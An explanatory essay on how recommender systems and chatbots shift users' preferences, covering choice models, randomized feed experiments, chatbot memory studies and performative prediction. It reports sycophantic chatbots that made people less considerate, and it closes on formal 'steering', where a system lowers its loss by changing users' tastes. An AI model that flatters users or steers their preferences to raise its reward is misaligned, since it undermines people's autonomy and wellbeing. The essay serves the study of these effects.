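# How AI systems change their users' preferences: performative prediction, reinforcement learning and other formal models

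## What does it mean to say that a system changed someone's preferences?

A recommender system is software that picks the few posts, videos, songs or products that a particular person will see from a very large stock. Social media feeds, streaming services and online shops depend on them. AI assistants do something similar when they store earlier conversations and adapt to them. In each case the system infers what people want from what they do, and its output then influences what they do next and perhaps what they want. Researchers in several fields have built mathematical models of this mutual influence, using different definitions of a change in the person.

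Recommender systems share a basic loop. In *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026), the system scores every item for every user and shows each user the highest-scoring ones. The user picks from that list or from items they already know about. The system then retrains on the data its previous version produced and scores the items again. By then, the user may have changed too. Because behaviour and preferences affect each other, a nudge towards some kind of content can start a runaway loop that shifts the preferences themselves over time, according to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022). Chatbots with memory have a different loop. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) points out that a user at the 500th interaction is responding to a different chatbot from the one at the 10th, partly because of the user's own behaviour.

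Many standard algorithms do not model how people change in response to them. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (2024) gives the example of matrix factorization, which predicts missing ratings from a table of known ones and assumes that none of the ratings, known or missing, change over time. Any effect such a system has on its users is therefore a side effect that its model cannot represent.

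### Four changes that look alike in click data

Suppose a platform's records show that a woman now clicks on far more sensational video clips than she did last year. At least four things could have happened.

The simplest explanation for a change in what someone clicks on is that her exposure changed. Say she clicks on half the news items she sees and a fifth of the clips, and these rates stay fixed. If her feed holds 90 news items and 10 clips, she will click on about 45 news items and 2 clips, so clips make up 4% of her clicks. If the platform switches to 50 of each, she will click on about 25 news items and 10 clips, and the share rises to 29% even though nothing about her has changed. People can also find items without a recommender, but only items they are aware of. *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (2025) models these as a separate "candidate set"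 for each user at each moment. An item outside both the feed and that set gets no clicks, however much the person would like it.

Her behaviour could also have changed without any change in taste. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) describes someone who opens a music service at work to hear calm music. The service plays one track after another until the listener steps in. The platform earns more from a longer session, but the listener benefits only if the music is calm. The session's length depends on the listener's quick, automatic reactions, so a different track order could lengthen it without changing what the listener wants.

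A third possibility is a change of belief. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) gives the example of a person who buys fluoride toothpaste because they think fluoride prevents cavities. If they stop believing that, they may well stop preferring the toothpaste, though they care about their teeth as much as ever. The woman with the clips might likewise have come to think that they contain news she can't get elsewhere. One test is whether correcting the belief would undo the change, but it is a rough one, because information can also change a person in ways that outlast the correction.

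A preference shift is a lasting change in what a person would choose or value, as distinct from a change in what they see or click. Offered the same items as before, and holding the same beliefs about them, the person would now choose differently and keep doing so.

Researchers do not always distinguish beliefs from preferences. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, acknowledge that the literature often uses "preferences" for beliefs and moods as well. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, use separate variables for belief and preference and allow one to affect the other. Many models represent both with one number, so a "preference shift" in such a model could be a change of belief in the real person.

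A system's estimate of a user's preferences can change while the preferences stay the same. A feed that starts with no data about a user will revise its estimates quickly and narrow its recommendations, even if the user never changes. The survey *Accounting for AI and Users Shaping One Another* (Dean, Dong and colleagues, 2024) therefore excludes any model in which only the estimate changes. The distinction is hard to draw in live data. Ashton and Franklin list three explanations that become difficult to tell apart once a system keeps retraining: the system learned about its users, the users changed, or the system taught them to behave in ways that score well on its objective.

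### Why preferences have to be inferred

Logs don't record preferences directly, so researchers usually infer them from choices. This approach, which economists call revealed preference, assumes that someone who chose A when B was available considered A at least as good as B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how easily this inference fails. Erna, a polite dinner guest, turns down an apple when it is the last piece of fruit in the basket, but would take it if there were also an orange. The rule implies that she prefers nothing to an apple in the first case and an apple to nothing in the second. She likes apples equally in both cases, but taking one is impolite when it is the last piece of fruit.

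To get from choices to preferences, then, a researcher has to assume a choice model, meaning a rule for how a person with given preferences picks from a given list. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, use a common one, the conditional logit:

chance of choosing an item ∝ (the item's share of the list) × exp(β × the item's value to the person)

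The symbol ∝ means "proportional to", and β measures how consistently the person chooses what they value. At β = 0, value has no effect on the choice, and at a high β the person nearly always picks the item they value most. The first factor accounts for exposure. In the second, β and value appear only as a product, so a strong taste that the person follows loosely can leave the same record of choices as a mild taste that they follow closely. For example, if two items are equally common, the person picks the more valued one 88% of the time whether it is worth 2 units more and β is 1, or it is worth 1 unit more and β is 2.

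The ambiguity goes beyond this one formula. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that a person's behaviour does not uniquely determine what they want and how they go about getting it. Someone who opens every sensational clip may enjoy them and choose well, or dislike them and choose badly. Favouring the simplest explanation doesn't solve the problem, since some simple explanations are badly wrong about what the person wants. They conclude that researchers must add assumptions that observation cannot supply. *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022) treats behaviour plus a correct account of the person's rationality as enough to deduce the preferences.

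Carroll and colleagues found in simulation that an incorrect choice model tended to predict held-out choices worse, so a designer can catch some errors by comparing candidate models. This check works only where the candidates predict different choices. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) makes the related point that a model can predict what a person does and still fail to identify what they value.

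Asking people what they prefer is the obvious alternative, but it has limits. In *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026), users ranked urgency as the most important reason for wanting an AI's help with writing, yet urgency had almost no correlation with what they chose. They ranked the effort a task required lower, though its correlation was about 0.6. The average ranks were close (2.06 for urgency and 2.18 for effort), so urgency's high rank is more surprising than the order of the two. This is evidence that people explain their choices poorly, which doesn't mean that they don't know what they want. But stated and revealed preferences differ elsewhere too, and *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) connects the gap on social media to feeds that reward fast, automatic reactions over reflective ones. People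 also form their preferences partly during an interaction, so they may not have a settled preference to report when asked.

### What a model of the loop has to specify

Dean and colleagues describe the loop as two linked systems, the AI and the user, each taking the other's output as its input. Together with the problems above, this means that a model has to specify five things.

- The user state: the hidden variables, such as tastes, beliefs, mood and trust, that determine how a person responds next.
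- The update rule, which says how the state moves after each thing the system shows or says. In many models taste drifts towards the recommended content, in some it drifts away, and in others people get bored.
- What the system observes. This is usually clicks, ratings or watch time, and it may be too little to recover the state.
- What the system optimizes. When Twitter published its ranking formula in 2023, it turned out to multiply the predicted probability of each kind of engagement by a weight and add up the results, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explains. The company, now X, released the complete code for its For You feed in January 2026, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026).
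- The baseline: how the person would have developed without the system, or under some neutral one.

A two-line toy model from Dean and colleagues includes the first three. The user state is an attention span, which after each video becomes half its old value plus the video's quality. Watch time is quality times attention span. If a user starts with an attention span of 2 and sees only videos of quality 0.5, watch time is 1 for the first video, 0.75 for the second and 0.625 for the third. An analyst who saw only those watch times might conclude that the user was losing interest in the subject, but the model has no variable for interest in a subject.

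Modellers most easily forget the baseline, which they need because people's preferences change even without the system. Comparing a person only with their own past attributes all of that change to the system, including changes that come with growing up. Carroll and colleagues approximate having no recommender with a feed of randomly chosen items. In their simulation, tastes drifted even under the random feed, in the opposite direction from the one in which the engagement-seeking systems pushed them. Comparison with a baseline shows how much the system changed someone, but whether the change was bad depends on which of the person's preferences should count, and researchers disagree about that.

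### A feed with news and clips

A small invented example will supply the remaining vocabulary. A feed shows one person one item at a time, either a news item or a sensational clip. The person clicks on news half the time. They click on a clip with probability x, which stands for their taste for clips and starts at 0.2. Each clip the feed shows moves x a tenth of the way towards 0.9, and each news item moves it a tenth of the way towards 0.2, whether or not the person clicks:

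after a clip: new x = x + 0.1 × (0.9 − x)

after a news item: new x = x + 0.1 × (0.2 − x)

A probability distribution lists the possible outcomes and the probability of each. For the first clip, the probability is 0.2 for a click and 0.8 for no click.

Loss measures how wrong a prediction was, and training a predictor means adjusting it to make the average loss as low as possible. A common choice of loss is the squared difference between the prediction and what happened, counting a click as 1 and no click as 0. If the system predicts 0.3 for the first clip, its average loss is 0.2 × 0.49 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 0.17. If it predicts 0.2, its average loss is 0.16, the lowest possible.

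A system that acts, rather than only predicts, needs a reward, which is a number it receives after each step. The system is built to make the total reward large. Here the reward is 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The horizon is the number of future steps whose rewards count toward this total. A policy is the rule a system uses to choose what to show or say, given what it has observed. Examples are "always show news" and "show a clip if the person clicked on the last one".

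A Markov decision process combines the possible states, the actions open to the system in each state, the probabilities of moving to each next state, and the reward. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. In the example, the state is x, the actions are "news" and "clip", and the two update formulas determine the next state. A real feed would not observe x, so it would have to estimate it from clicks.

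Suppose the feed shows two clips and then a news item.

| Step | Feed shows | Taste before | Chance of a click | Taste after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | clip | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.270 |
| 2 | clip | 0.270 | 0.270 | 0.333 |
| 3 | news | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.320 |

Over the first two steps, the person's taste for clips rises by two thirds. The click record will probably not show this change, because the chance that the person clicks on neither clip is 0.8 × 0.73, or about 58%.

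How far the feed moved this person depends on which feed we compare it with. If the feed had shown only news, x would have stayed at 0.2, so the shift after three steps is 0.12. If it had picked news or clips by coin toss, x would have reached 0.295 on average, so the shift is only 0.025.

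## What has been measured in people?

How much the invented feed changed its user's preferences depended on the baseline, and nobody can observe what a real person's preferences would have been without the feed. Randomized experiments get around this by assigning people by chance to an altered or an unaltered system and using the unaltered group as the baseline.

Most of the large experiments on feeds concern US politics. A common measure is affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other. People rate each party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Researchers report many other effects in standard deviations (s.d.), a unit based on how widely people differ. A shift of 0.1 s.d. moves someone from the middle of the population to about the 54th percentile.

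These ratings don't separate beliefs from preferences. A ranking of policy issues by importance is closer to a preference, though new information can change it too.

### Experiments on feeds

In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed of the accounts they followed and a feed selected by its algorithm. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid 4,965 US users to spend seven weeks on one of the two feeds, assigned at random. About a quarter had been using the chronological feed. Of these, the users who were moved to the algorithmic feed ended up 0.12 s.d. more conservative on an index of policy priorities and views on current events than those who stayed on the chronological feed. For example, 25% of those who moved considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed.

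Moving people the other way, from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one, changed none of the political measures. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because the algorithm had led some users to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still see after turning it off. Among people who had switched to the algorithm, even the chronological feed came to contain 9 percentage points more posts from conservative accounts than it otherwise would have. Some of the persistence may therefore come from the list of accounts people follow, which would keep exposing them to the same content whether or not their tastes had changed.

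Differences between the two groups of users could also help explain the asymmetry. Users who had chosen the chronological feed were older and more educated on average than those who had kept the default. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but the groups may differ in ways nobody measured. Neither switch had a detectable effect on affective polarization or on which party people identified with.

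Researchers can slightly change affective polarization by selecting which posts people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) had 1,256 X users install a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week. A language model flagged posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices. Moving those posts down the feed made people 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party, and adding more of them made people 2.5 degrees colder. Anger and sadness also shifted by 4 to 5 points out of 100 when people answered questions inside the feed, but the survey after the experiment found no significant change in emotions.

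*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used the same technique on Facebook, Reddit and X during and after the 2024 US election. It compared five alternative algorithms with the platforms' own ranking. Some moved constructive posts up, and one added news from credible sources. Taken together, the five algorithms reduced an index of affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and the gap between the parties by 1.5 degrees. Trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100.

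The experiment found no effect on well-being, empathy for the other party or support for partisan violence. It also found no effect on knowledge of the news, even among people whose feeds contained extra news. Users reported slightly fewer good experiences on the platforms. The polarization result was significant at the 5% level, but with ten main outcomes, an unadjusted 5% threshold would give at least one false positive about 40% of the time if the tests were independent. The estimated effects of all five algorithms on polarization were in the same direction, which is some evidence against a false positive, although all five were compared with the same control group.

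Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, tested YouTube's reputation for radicalizing viewers in four experiments with 8,883 people on a copy of the site. In three experiments, viewers picked each next video from four suggestions, which were either balanced or mostly from the same side as the video they had just watched. The fourth compared video sequences that stayed equally extreme with sequences that became more extreme. The recommendations changed what people watched and for how long, but had no detectable polarizing effect on their attitudes. Which video came first did affect political moderates, so the surveys could detect some changes.

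Haroon and colleagues ran a longer experiment on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users. Nudging the recommendations towards balanced news led people to watch more of it, again with no detectable effect on their attitudes.

These results follow well-known null findings from the 2020 US election, when Meta let academics run experiments on its platforms. In *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) cut the share of posts users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third. None of the eight attitude measures changed. Users also became more likely to engage with the like-minded posts they still saw, which partly offset the reduction. In a companion study, Guess and colleagues (2023) replaced the algorithmic feeds of Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. According to Gauthier and colleagues, this greatly changed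 the political content users saw, reduced engagement and had no detectable effect on attitudes.

| Study | Platform | People | Time on altered feed | Change in what people saw | Change in attitudes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 4,965 | 7 weeks | Conservative posts made up 14.6% of chronological feeds and 17.1% of algorithmic ones | 0.12 s.d. more conservative after switching on; none after switching off |
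| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, Reddit, X | 9,386 | Up to 6 months | Constructive, surprising or news posts moved up or added | Gap between parties 1.5 degrees smaller |
| Piccardi and colleagues | X | 1,256 | 7 days | Hostile posts down 91% or up 23% | About 2 degrees warmer or colder towards the other party |
| Liu, Hu and colleagues | Copy of YouTube | 8,883 | 15 to 30 minutes | Three of four suggestions from one side, or two of four | None detected |
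| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | 23,377 | 3 months | Like-minded sources at 36% of posts seen, against 54% | None detected |

The null and positive results are more compatible than they first appear. Nyhan and colleagues can rule out effects of 0.12 s.d. or more, but the effect that Stray and colleagues found is less than a quarter of that size, so the Facebook experiment could easily have missed it. The largest attitude effect in the table, on X, is right at the 0.12 s.d. limit. Both 2020 experiments also took something away from people who had already used the algorithm for years, and Gauthier and colleagues found no effect in that direction either.

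None of these studies shows a lasting change in preferences. Stray, Nyhan and Gauthier, each with colleagues, surveyed people who were still using an altered feed. Piccardi and colleagues surveyed people a day after their experiment ended. To show that a change lasts, researchers would have to return everyone to the same feed and survey them again some months later.

### Do tastes stay fixed while an algorithm learns them?

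A simpler experiment, on comics rather than politics, tested an assumption that many recommenders depend on. A multi-armed bandit is an algorithm that repeatedly picks one of several options, observes a reward and gradually favours the options with the highest average rewards. The standard version assumes that each option's average reward never changes. If that were true of people's enjoyment of comics, the order in which they read them wouldn't affect how much they enjoyed each one.

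In *A Field Test of Bandit Algorithms for Recommendations*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2023) had 78 US crowdworkers read the same 50 comics, ten from each of five series, and rate each one from 1 to 9. Forty of them cycled through the series, while the other 38 read all ten comics from one series before starting the next. On average, the cycling group rated liberal political cartoons 0.57 points higher than the other group did, conservative ones 0.45 higher and family comics 0.29 higher. The differences for office humour and gag comics were too small to distinguish from chance.

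These averages combine opposite results from two groups. People who read comics every day rated them higher when each series came in a block, by 0.4 to 0.7 points depending on the series, while people who read them less often rated them higher when the series alternated, by 0.6 to 1.5 points. The paper suggests that occasional readers may want variety while they explore, or may tire of a series faster.

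The subgroups had only 16 to 23 people each. The confidence intervals are also probably too narrow, because they come from resampling individual ratings, which ignores that some people rate everything highly. A larger limitation is that the session took less than half an hour. Someone who is sick of political cartoons after ten in a row may enjoy them again tomorrow. The experiment is evidence that enjoyment changes within a session, but it doesn't show whether anyone's taste in comics changed.

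### Assistants

Researchers have less evidence on AI assistants, and most of it is very recent. The most detailed study is *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind. It analysed 992 people who talked to a chatbot about their relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's chatbot received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a summary of a long survey the person had filled in beforehand, and the third's received no information about them.

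In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot with each session and rated it more competent and more useful. They also reported more intimate conversations and became more willing to follow its advice. The daily changes were small (0.08 to 0.19 standard deviations) but added up over the week. By the end, people also found it more acceptable to seek friendship or care from a chatbot and to share intimate information with one. Personalization made little difference to most of these trends, so Akbulut and colleagues attribute them mainly to repeated exposure.

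That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. Everyone talked to a chatbot, so there is no baseline of people who didn't. Answering the same questions every day or the order of the topics could have changed some of the answers. Randomization supports only the comparisons between the three groups.

In most of those comparisons, personalization had no detectable effect. The null results were for closeness, regret about sharing information, the number of impossible suggestions people accepted from the chatbot, and their confidence in their own abilities. The study was designed to detect effects of 0.30 standard deviations, so it could have missed smaller ones.

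Akbulut and colleagues did find that people with a personalized chatbot were less willing to take its advice after the first session, by 0.35 to 0.41 standard deviations. Memory can't explain this, because the chatbot had no earlier conversations to draw on that day. They suspect the cause was the instructions that told it to personalize. In an exploratory analysis, disclosure of personal details also grew faster among people whose chatbot remembered earlier conversations. These people didn't describe their conversations as more intimate than the other groups did, so a survey alone would have missed the change.

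Akbulut and colleagues report that participants became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice, except in the group whose chatbot had the survey, where comfort with friends and experts held steady. The evidence for the drop is indirect, because the statistical model compares comfort with humans and comfort with chatbots after the study, adjusting for each person's starting level. The survey group's advantage over the control group is clearer for experts (0.29 s.d.) than for friends, where the difference was not significant after correction.

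Other trials suggest that an assistant's manner matters more than what it knows about the user. According to Akbulut and colleagues, Kirk and colleagues (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its users and found some effects on attachment. Access to past chats had no effect on users' social and emotional health, but made them more likely to see the chatbot as a friend rather than a tool. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) found that tailoring political arguments to a person added little persuasion compared with changing the model's size, training or rhetorical strategy.

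Sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to agree with or flatter its users, seems to affect how people treat one another. Akbulut and colleagues cite experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026), in which sycophantic advice reduced people's intentions to behave considerately in a conflict, and work by Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in which longer exposure made people less satisfied with human interaction.

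Users may also become dependent on the assistant. Fabes and colleagues describe a four-week randomized trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI (Fang and colleagues, 2025), in which emotional dependence varied with the type of conversation and with whether people typed or talked. People who trusted the chatbot more at the start became more dependent. Fabes and colleagues also cite a 2026 survey, also by a Liu and colleagues, that linked frequent use to emotional attachment. Attachment was associated with higher well-being and a less clear sense of self. The survey was taken at one moment, so it can't show which came first, and people who are unsure of themselves may use chatbots more.

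### The question changes the answer

Nearly all of these results come from asking people questions, and the way a question is asked can shift the preferences people express. Kanwal and Tran review older evidence that people are more likely to favour a medical treatment when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate, and that preferences can depend on whether people choose between options, rate them or put a price on them.

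Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, studied this in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a way of training AI in which people compare pairs of outputs or behaviours and a system infers what they value from their choices. The experiments used a driving game in which each move loses 1 point, a coin earns 1 and reaching the goal earns 50. Suppose the vehicle in one clip has collected more points so far, while the vehicle in another has made better decisions about reaching the goal. Someone who cares only about the final score could reasonably prefer either clip, depending on whether they think the question is which vehicle has more points so far or which has made better decisions.

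In one experiment, changing only the question moved people's answers towards the interpretation the researchers wanted, but the effect was significant only for some interpretations in some versions of the game. Showing people the relevant scores worked more reliably, as did training them to judge clips in a particular way. The training did not always carry over to a new task, possibly because people were tired. None of these experiments was meant to change what people wanted from the game.

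Surveys that measure preference shifts therefore have to use the same wording before and after. When an assistant asks users what they want and chooses its own wording, a change in their answers could come from a change in their preferences or in the wording.

### What short experiments can miss

The main objection to the null results is that the experiments were too short and too small in scope. Attitudes may drift slowly. If a feed moved people by 0.01 s.d. a month, the shift after three months would be 0.03 s.d., well below what Nyhan and colleagues could detect. After ten years at the same rate, it would be 1.2 s.d., which is very large. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the X study's researchers works, similarly says in its summary that deep political identities may take much longer to shift than the several weeks an experiment lasts.

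Comparing a treatment group with a control group can also miss effects that reach both. If a platform's ranking rewards angry posts, for example, writers may produce more of them, and people in both groups then read angrier posts. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) raises this objection to the 2020 Meta experiments. In their own study, Milli and colleagues asked Twitter users how individual posts made them feel about each political side. Posts chosen by the engagement algorithm left people with a worse view of the other side than posts from a chronological feed did, though this doesn't show whether the feeling lasted.

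Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment has the same limitation. They expect a change for all users to have a larger effect, partly because less polarized people share less polarizing content and writers would adapt. Their extension also worked only on desktop computers, while most people use social media on their phones.

The reply is that these are reasons to look for an effect, not evidence of one. Liu, Hu and colleagues complain that a growing number of studies take the harms of recommendation algorithms for granted and go straight to related questions. They argue that the consistent lack of short-term effects makes sweeping claims about radicalization hard to sustain, though they don't claim that the algorithms are harmless. Akbulut and colleagues similarly argue that designers and policymakers should test their assumptions about the harms of personalized assistants before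 building safeguards around them.

The data give some reason to doubt that a feed's effects accumulate steadily. Stray and colleagues found an effect on polarization after several months that was no larger than the one Piccardi and colleagues found after a week. The two teams changed feeds in different ways, so the comparison is rough, but it fits the idea that people adjust to a new feed and then settle. Stray and colleagues think they measured a settled effect, since users usually adapt to a platform change within about three months.

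The point about scope is harder to answer, because randomizing individuals can't settle it however long the experiment runs. Researchers would have to vary the algorithm across whole communities or platforms. Experiments that take people off a platform altogether only partly address the question, because those people still live among others who use it. Gauthier and colleagues note that leaving Facebook reduced political polarization in a 2018 experiment, which suggests that the platform as a whole can have effects that changes to its ranking don't reveal.

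### Which modelling assumptions fit the data

Whether it is reasonable to assume fixed preferences depends on what is being modelled. The assumption is a poor fit for how much people enjoy the next comic, but a good approximation for party identification over a few weeks or months, since no experiment covered here detected a change in it.

Anger rose and fell while people used the feed and was gone by the final survey, views on current issues changed over seven weeks, and party identification did not change. These differences suggest that a model needs more than one variable for the user, because a single variable would get the speed of at least two of the three wrong.

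Models also need to let the direction of change vary between people. In the model in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, preferences move towards whatever the system recommends. The X experiment is compatible with that, although the effect seemed to come from Republicans and independents, with Democrats largely unaffected. In the comics experiment, repetition appeared to help for daily readers and hurt for occasional ones. An update rule with the same pull for everyone could not reproduce either pattern.

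A less visible assumption is that changes in taste are reversible. In the invented feed of news and clips, showing only news would eventually bring the person's taste for clips back to 0.2. The results from X suggest that turning an algorithm off may not undo the effects of turning it on. A modeller could represent this by adding the list of followed accounts to the model's state, without assuming that the person's tastes have changed permanently.

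For assistants, the DeepMind study supports an update rule in which the number of conversations matters more than whether the assistant remembers them, at least over five days. The study gives no figure for a year, and the feed experiments give none for a decade. The long-run drift in a simulation therefore comes from the rate the modeller chooses and the assumption that small changes keep adding up.

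## How does performative prediction describe the feedback between a model and its users?

Performative prediction does not require choosing a rate of drift. It leaves out how people change and considers only what data they would end up producing under each model a platform might deploy. Performativity here means the causal influence of a prediction on the thing it predicts. As *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) explains, the word comes from the philosophy of language. Saying "I promise" is performative because it makes a promise rather than describing one.

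### From economic forecasts to machine learning

In 1928, the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that a forecast people trust will change what they do, and so change the economy it was about. He concluded that economic theory and statistics alone could not produce accurate forecasts. Traffic predictions have the same difficulty. If an app reports that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and it fills up. Recommendations, by contrast, tend to help the predictions behind them come true. In an example from *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a platform prominently displays a video that its model expects a visitor to like, which makes a click more likely.

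In 1954 Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a forecast can come true even when people react to it. Suppose the forecast and the outcome are both numbers between 0 and 1, and write R(f) for the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast f. The forecast comes true if R(f) = f. Such a forecast must exist if R is continuous, meaning that the outcome never jumps when the forecast changes slightly. Because the outcome is always between 0 and 1, R(f) − f is at least zero when f = 0 and at most zero when f = 1, so by continuity it must equal zero for some f.

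This argument shows that a self-consistent forecast exists, but gives no practical way to find it. It also concerns a single public number, whereas a recommender makes separate predictions for millions of people. In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues adapted the idea to machine learning and asked whether ordinary retraining would find the equivalent of a self-consistent forecast.

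### The distribution map

Standard machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution, whatever model the designer picks. Perdomo and colleagues replaced that fixed distribution with a distribution map, D. If θ is the set of numbers that specifies a model, D(θ) is the distribution of data that people produce after the platform deploys that model.

Write Risk(θ, D(φ)) for the average loss of model θ on the data that model φ produces. The two models can differ, because a platform can test a new model on data it collected under the old one. The performative risk of a model is its average loss on its own data:

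PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

There are then two senses in which a model can be the best one:

- A model is performatively stable if no other model fits its data better. Retraining on those data returns the same model.
- A model is performatively optimal if its performative risk is the lowest of all models, with each model judged on the data that it would itself produce.

Stability and optimality are the same when the distribution is fixed, but with a distribution map, a model can have either property without the other. Stability is also much easier to check. As Kehrenberg and colleagues point out, a platform only has to collect data under the current model, refit, and see whether the model changes. To check optimality, it would have to know how people would behave under every model it hasn't deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare a stable model to an echo chamber, since the data it produces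 contains no evidence against it.

The invented feed of news and clips makes the difference concrete. Suppose the platform has a large number of users, all like the one described earlier. Its model is a single number t, the predicted chance that a user will click on a clip. It shows clips with frequency t, so a higher prediction means more clips. Clips then pull a user's taste towards 0.9 for a share t of the time, and news pulls it towards 0.2 for the rest. In the long run, taste averages

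0.2 + 0.7t

Under the distribution map, deploying t leads users to click on a share 0.2 + 0.7t of the clips. The platform has to wait for tastes to settle before it collects data, and 99% of the adjustment takes about 44 items.

With squared loss, the best-fitting prediction is the average click rate. If the platform starts by predicting 0.2, which is correct for users who have seen only news, users end up clicking on 34% of clips. Retraining raises the prediction to 0.34, the platform shows more clips, and the click rate rises again. Repeated retraining converges to 2/3, the prediction that satisfies t = 0.2 + 0.7t.

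To get the performative risk, note that a click costs (1 − t)² and a missed click costs t². Weighting these by how often they happen gives

PR(t) = 0.20 + 0.30t − 0.40t²

| Model | Prediction, and share of clips in the feed | Click rate once tastes settle | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.200 | 0.340 | 0.244 |
| Second | 0.340 | 0.438 | 0.256 |
| Third | 0.438 | 0.507 | 0.255 |
| Fourth | 0.507 | 0.555 | 0.249 |
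| Stable | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.222 |
| Optimal | 1.000 | 0.900 | 0.100 |

The optimal model predicts that users will click on every clip and shows them nothing else. Its loss is less than half that of the stable model, but retraining never reaches the optimal model. If the platform deployed it and then retrained, the new prediction would be 0.9, and later predictions would fall towards 2/3.

### Why retraining converges

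The feed converges because its distribution map isn't too steep. Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this in 2020. Their theorem has three conditions, each with a number attached:

- Strong convexity (γ). As the model changes, the loss curves upwards at least as much as a parabola whose second derivative is γ. This means that any given dataset has a single best model.
- Smoothness (β). Moving a data point by one unit changes the slope of the loss by at most β.
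- Sensitivity (ε). Changing the model by one unit moves the data by at most ε. The measure of movement is the earth mover's distance, which treats a distribution as a pile of earth and takes the least work needed to reshape one pile into another.

If ε is smaller than γ/β, retraining converges to a unique stable model from any starting point. Each round multiplies the distance to that model by at most εβ/γ.

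The proof shows how one round of retraining changes the distance d between two models, θ and φ.

1. By sensitivity, the data that the two models produce differ by at most εd.
2. By smoothness, this difference in the data changes the average slope of the loss by at most βεd, wherever we measure it.
3. Now retrain from φ. At the new model, the average slope on φ's data is zero, because that is what makes it the best fit. By the previous step, the slope on θ's data at the same point is at most βεd.
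4. By strong convexity, the slope on θ's data grows by at least γ for each unit of distance from the model that fits those data best. The two retrained models therefore can't be more than βεd/γ apart.

If εβ/γ is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together. Banach's fixed-point theorem then implies that retraining leaves exactly one model unchanged and that repeated retraining converges to it.

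In the feed, γ and β are both 2, so the threshold is 1. Sensitivity is 0.7, because raising the prediction by 0.1 raises the click rate by 0.07. The distance to the stable model should therefore shrink by 30% each round, and it does, falling from 0.467 to 0.327 and then to 0.229. After 11 rounds the prediction is within 0.01 of 2/3.

The theorem gives a sufficient condition, and retraining may not converge if any of the three assumptions is dropped. The theorem also assumes that the platform sees the whole distribution, but in practice it sees only a sample. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a later proof that a model updated after every observation still converges below the same threshold, as long as the updates get smaller over time.

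Perdomo (2025) gave a stronger answer to Morgenstern in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proving that a forecaster can always find predictions that match outcomes on average, even if people respond abruptly to small changes in the forecast. The method needs about as much data as ordinary learning. It applies when predictions affect only the outcome and not the other information about a person, and the forecaster may have to choose at random between several predictions. When outcomes are yes or no, the resulting predictor is also stable. Accurate prediction of people who react to predictions is therefore possible in principle, but the result may not be good.

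### Learning and steering

There are two ways to get a low performative risk. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate them by imagining that a platform currently runs model φ and is considering model θ:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's loss on people as they are now, and lowering it is learning. The term in brackets is the change in loss caused by people's response to the new model. Making this term negative is steering, because it lowers the loss by changing people.

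Suppose the platform has reached the stable prediction of 2/3 and considers switching to 1. Users currently click on two thirds of clips, so on current data the new model has a loss of 0.333, compared with 0.222 for the present one, and is worse by the standard of learning. But once users have seen only clips for a while, they click on 90% of them and the loss falls to 0.10. Steering contributes −0.233, which more than offsets the worse fit to current data.

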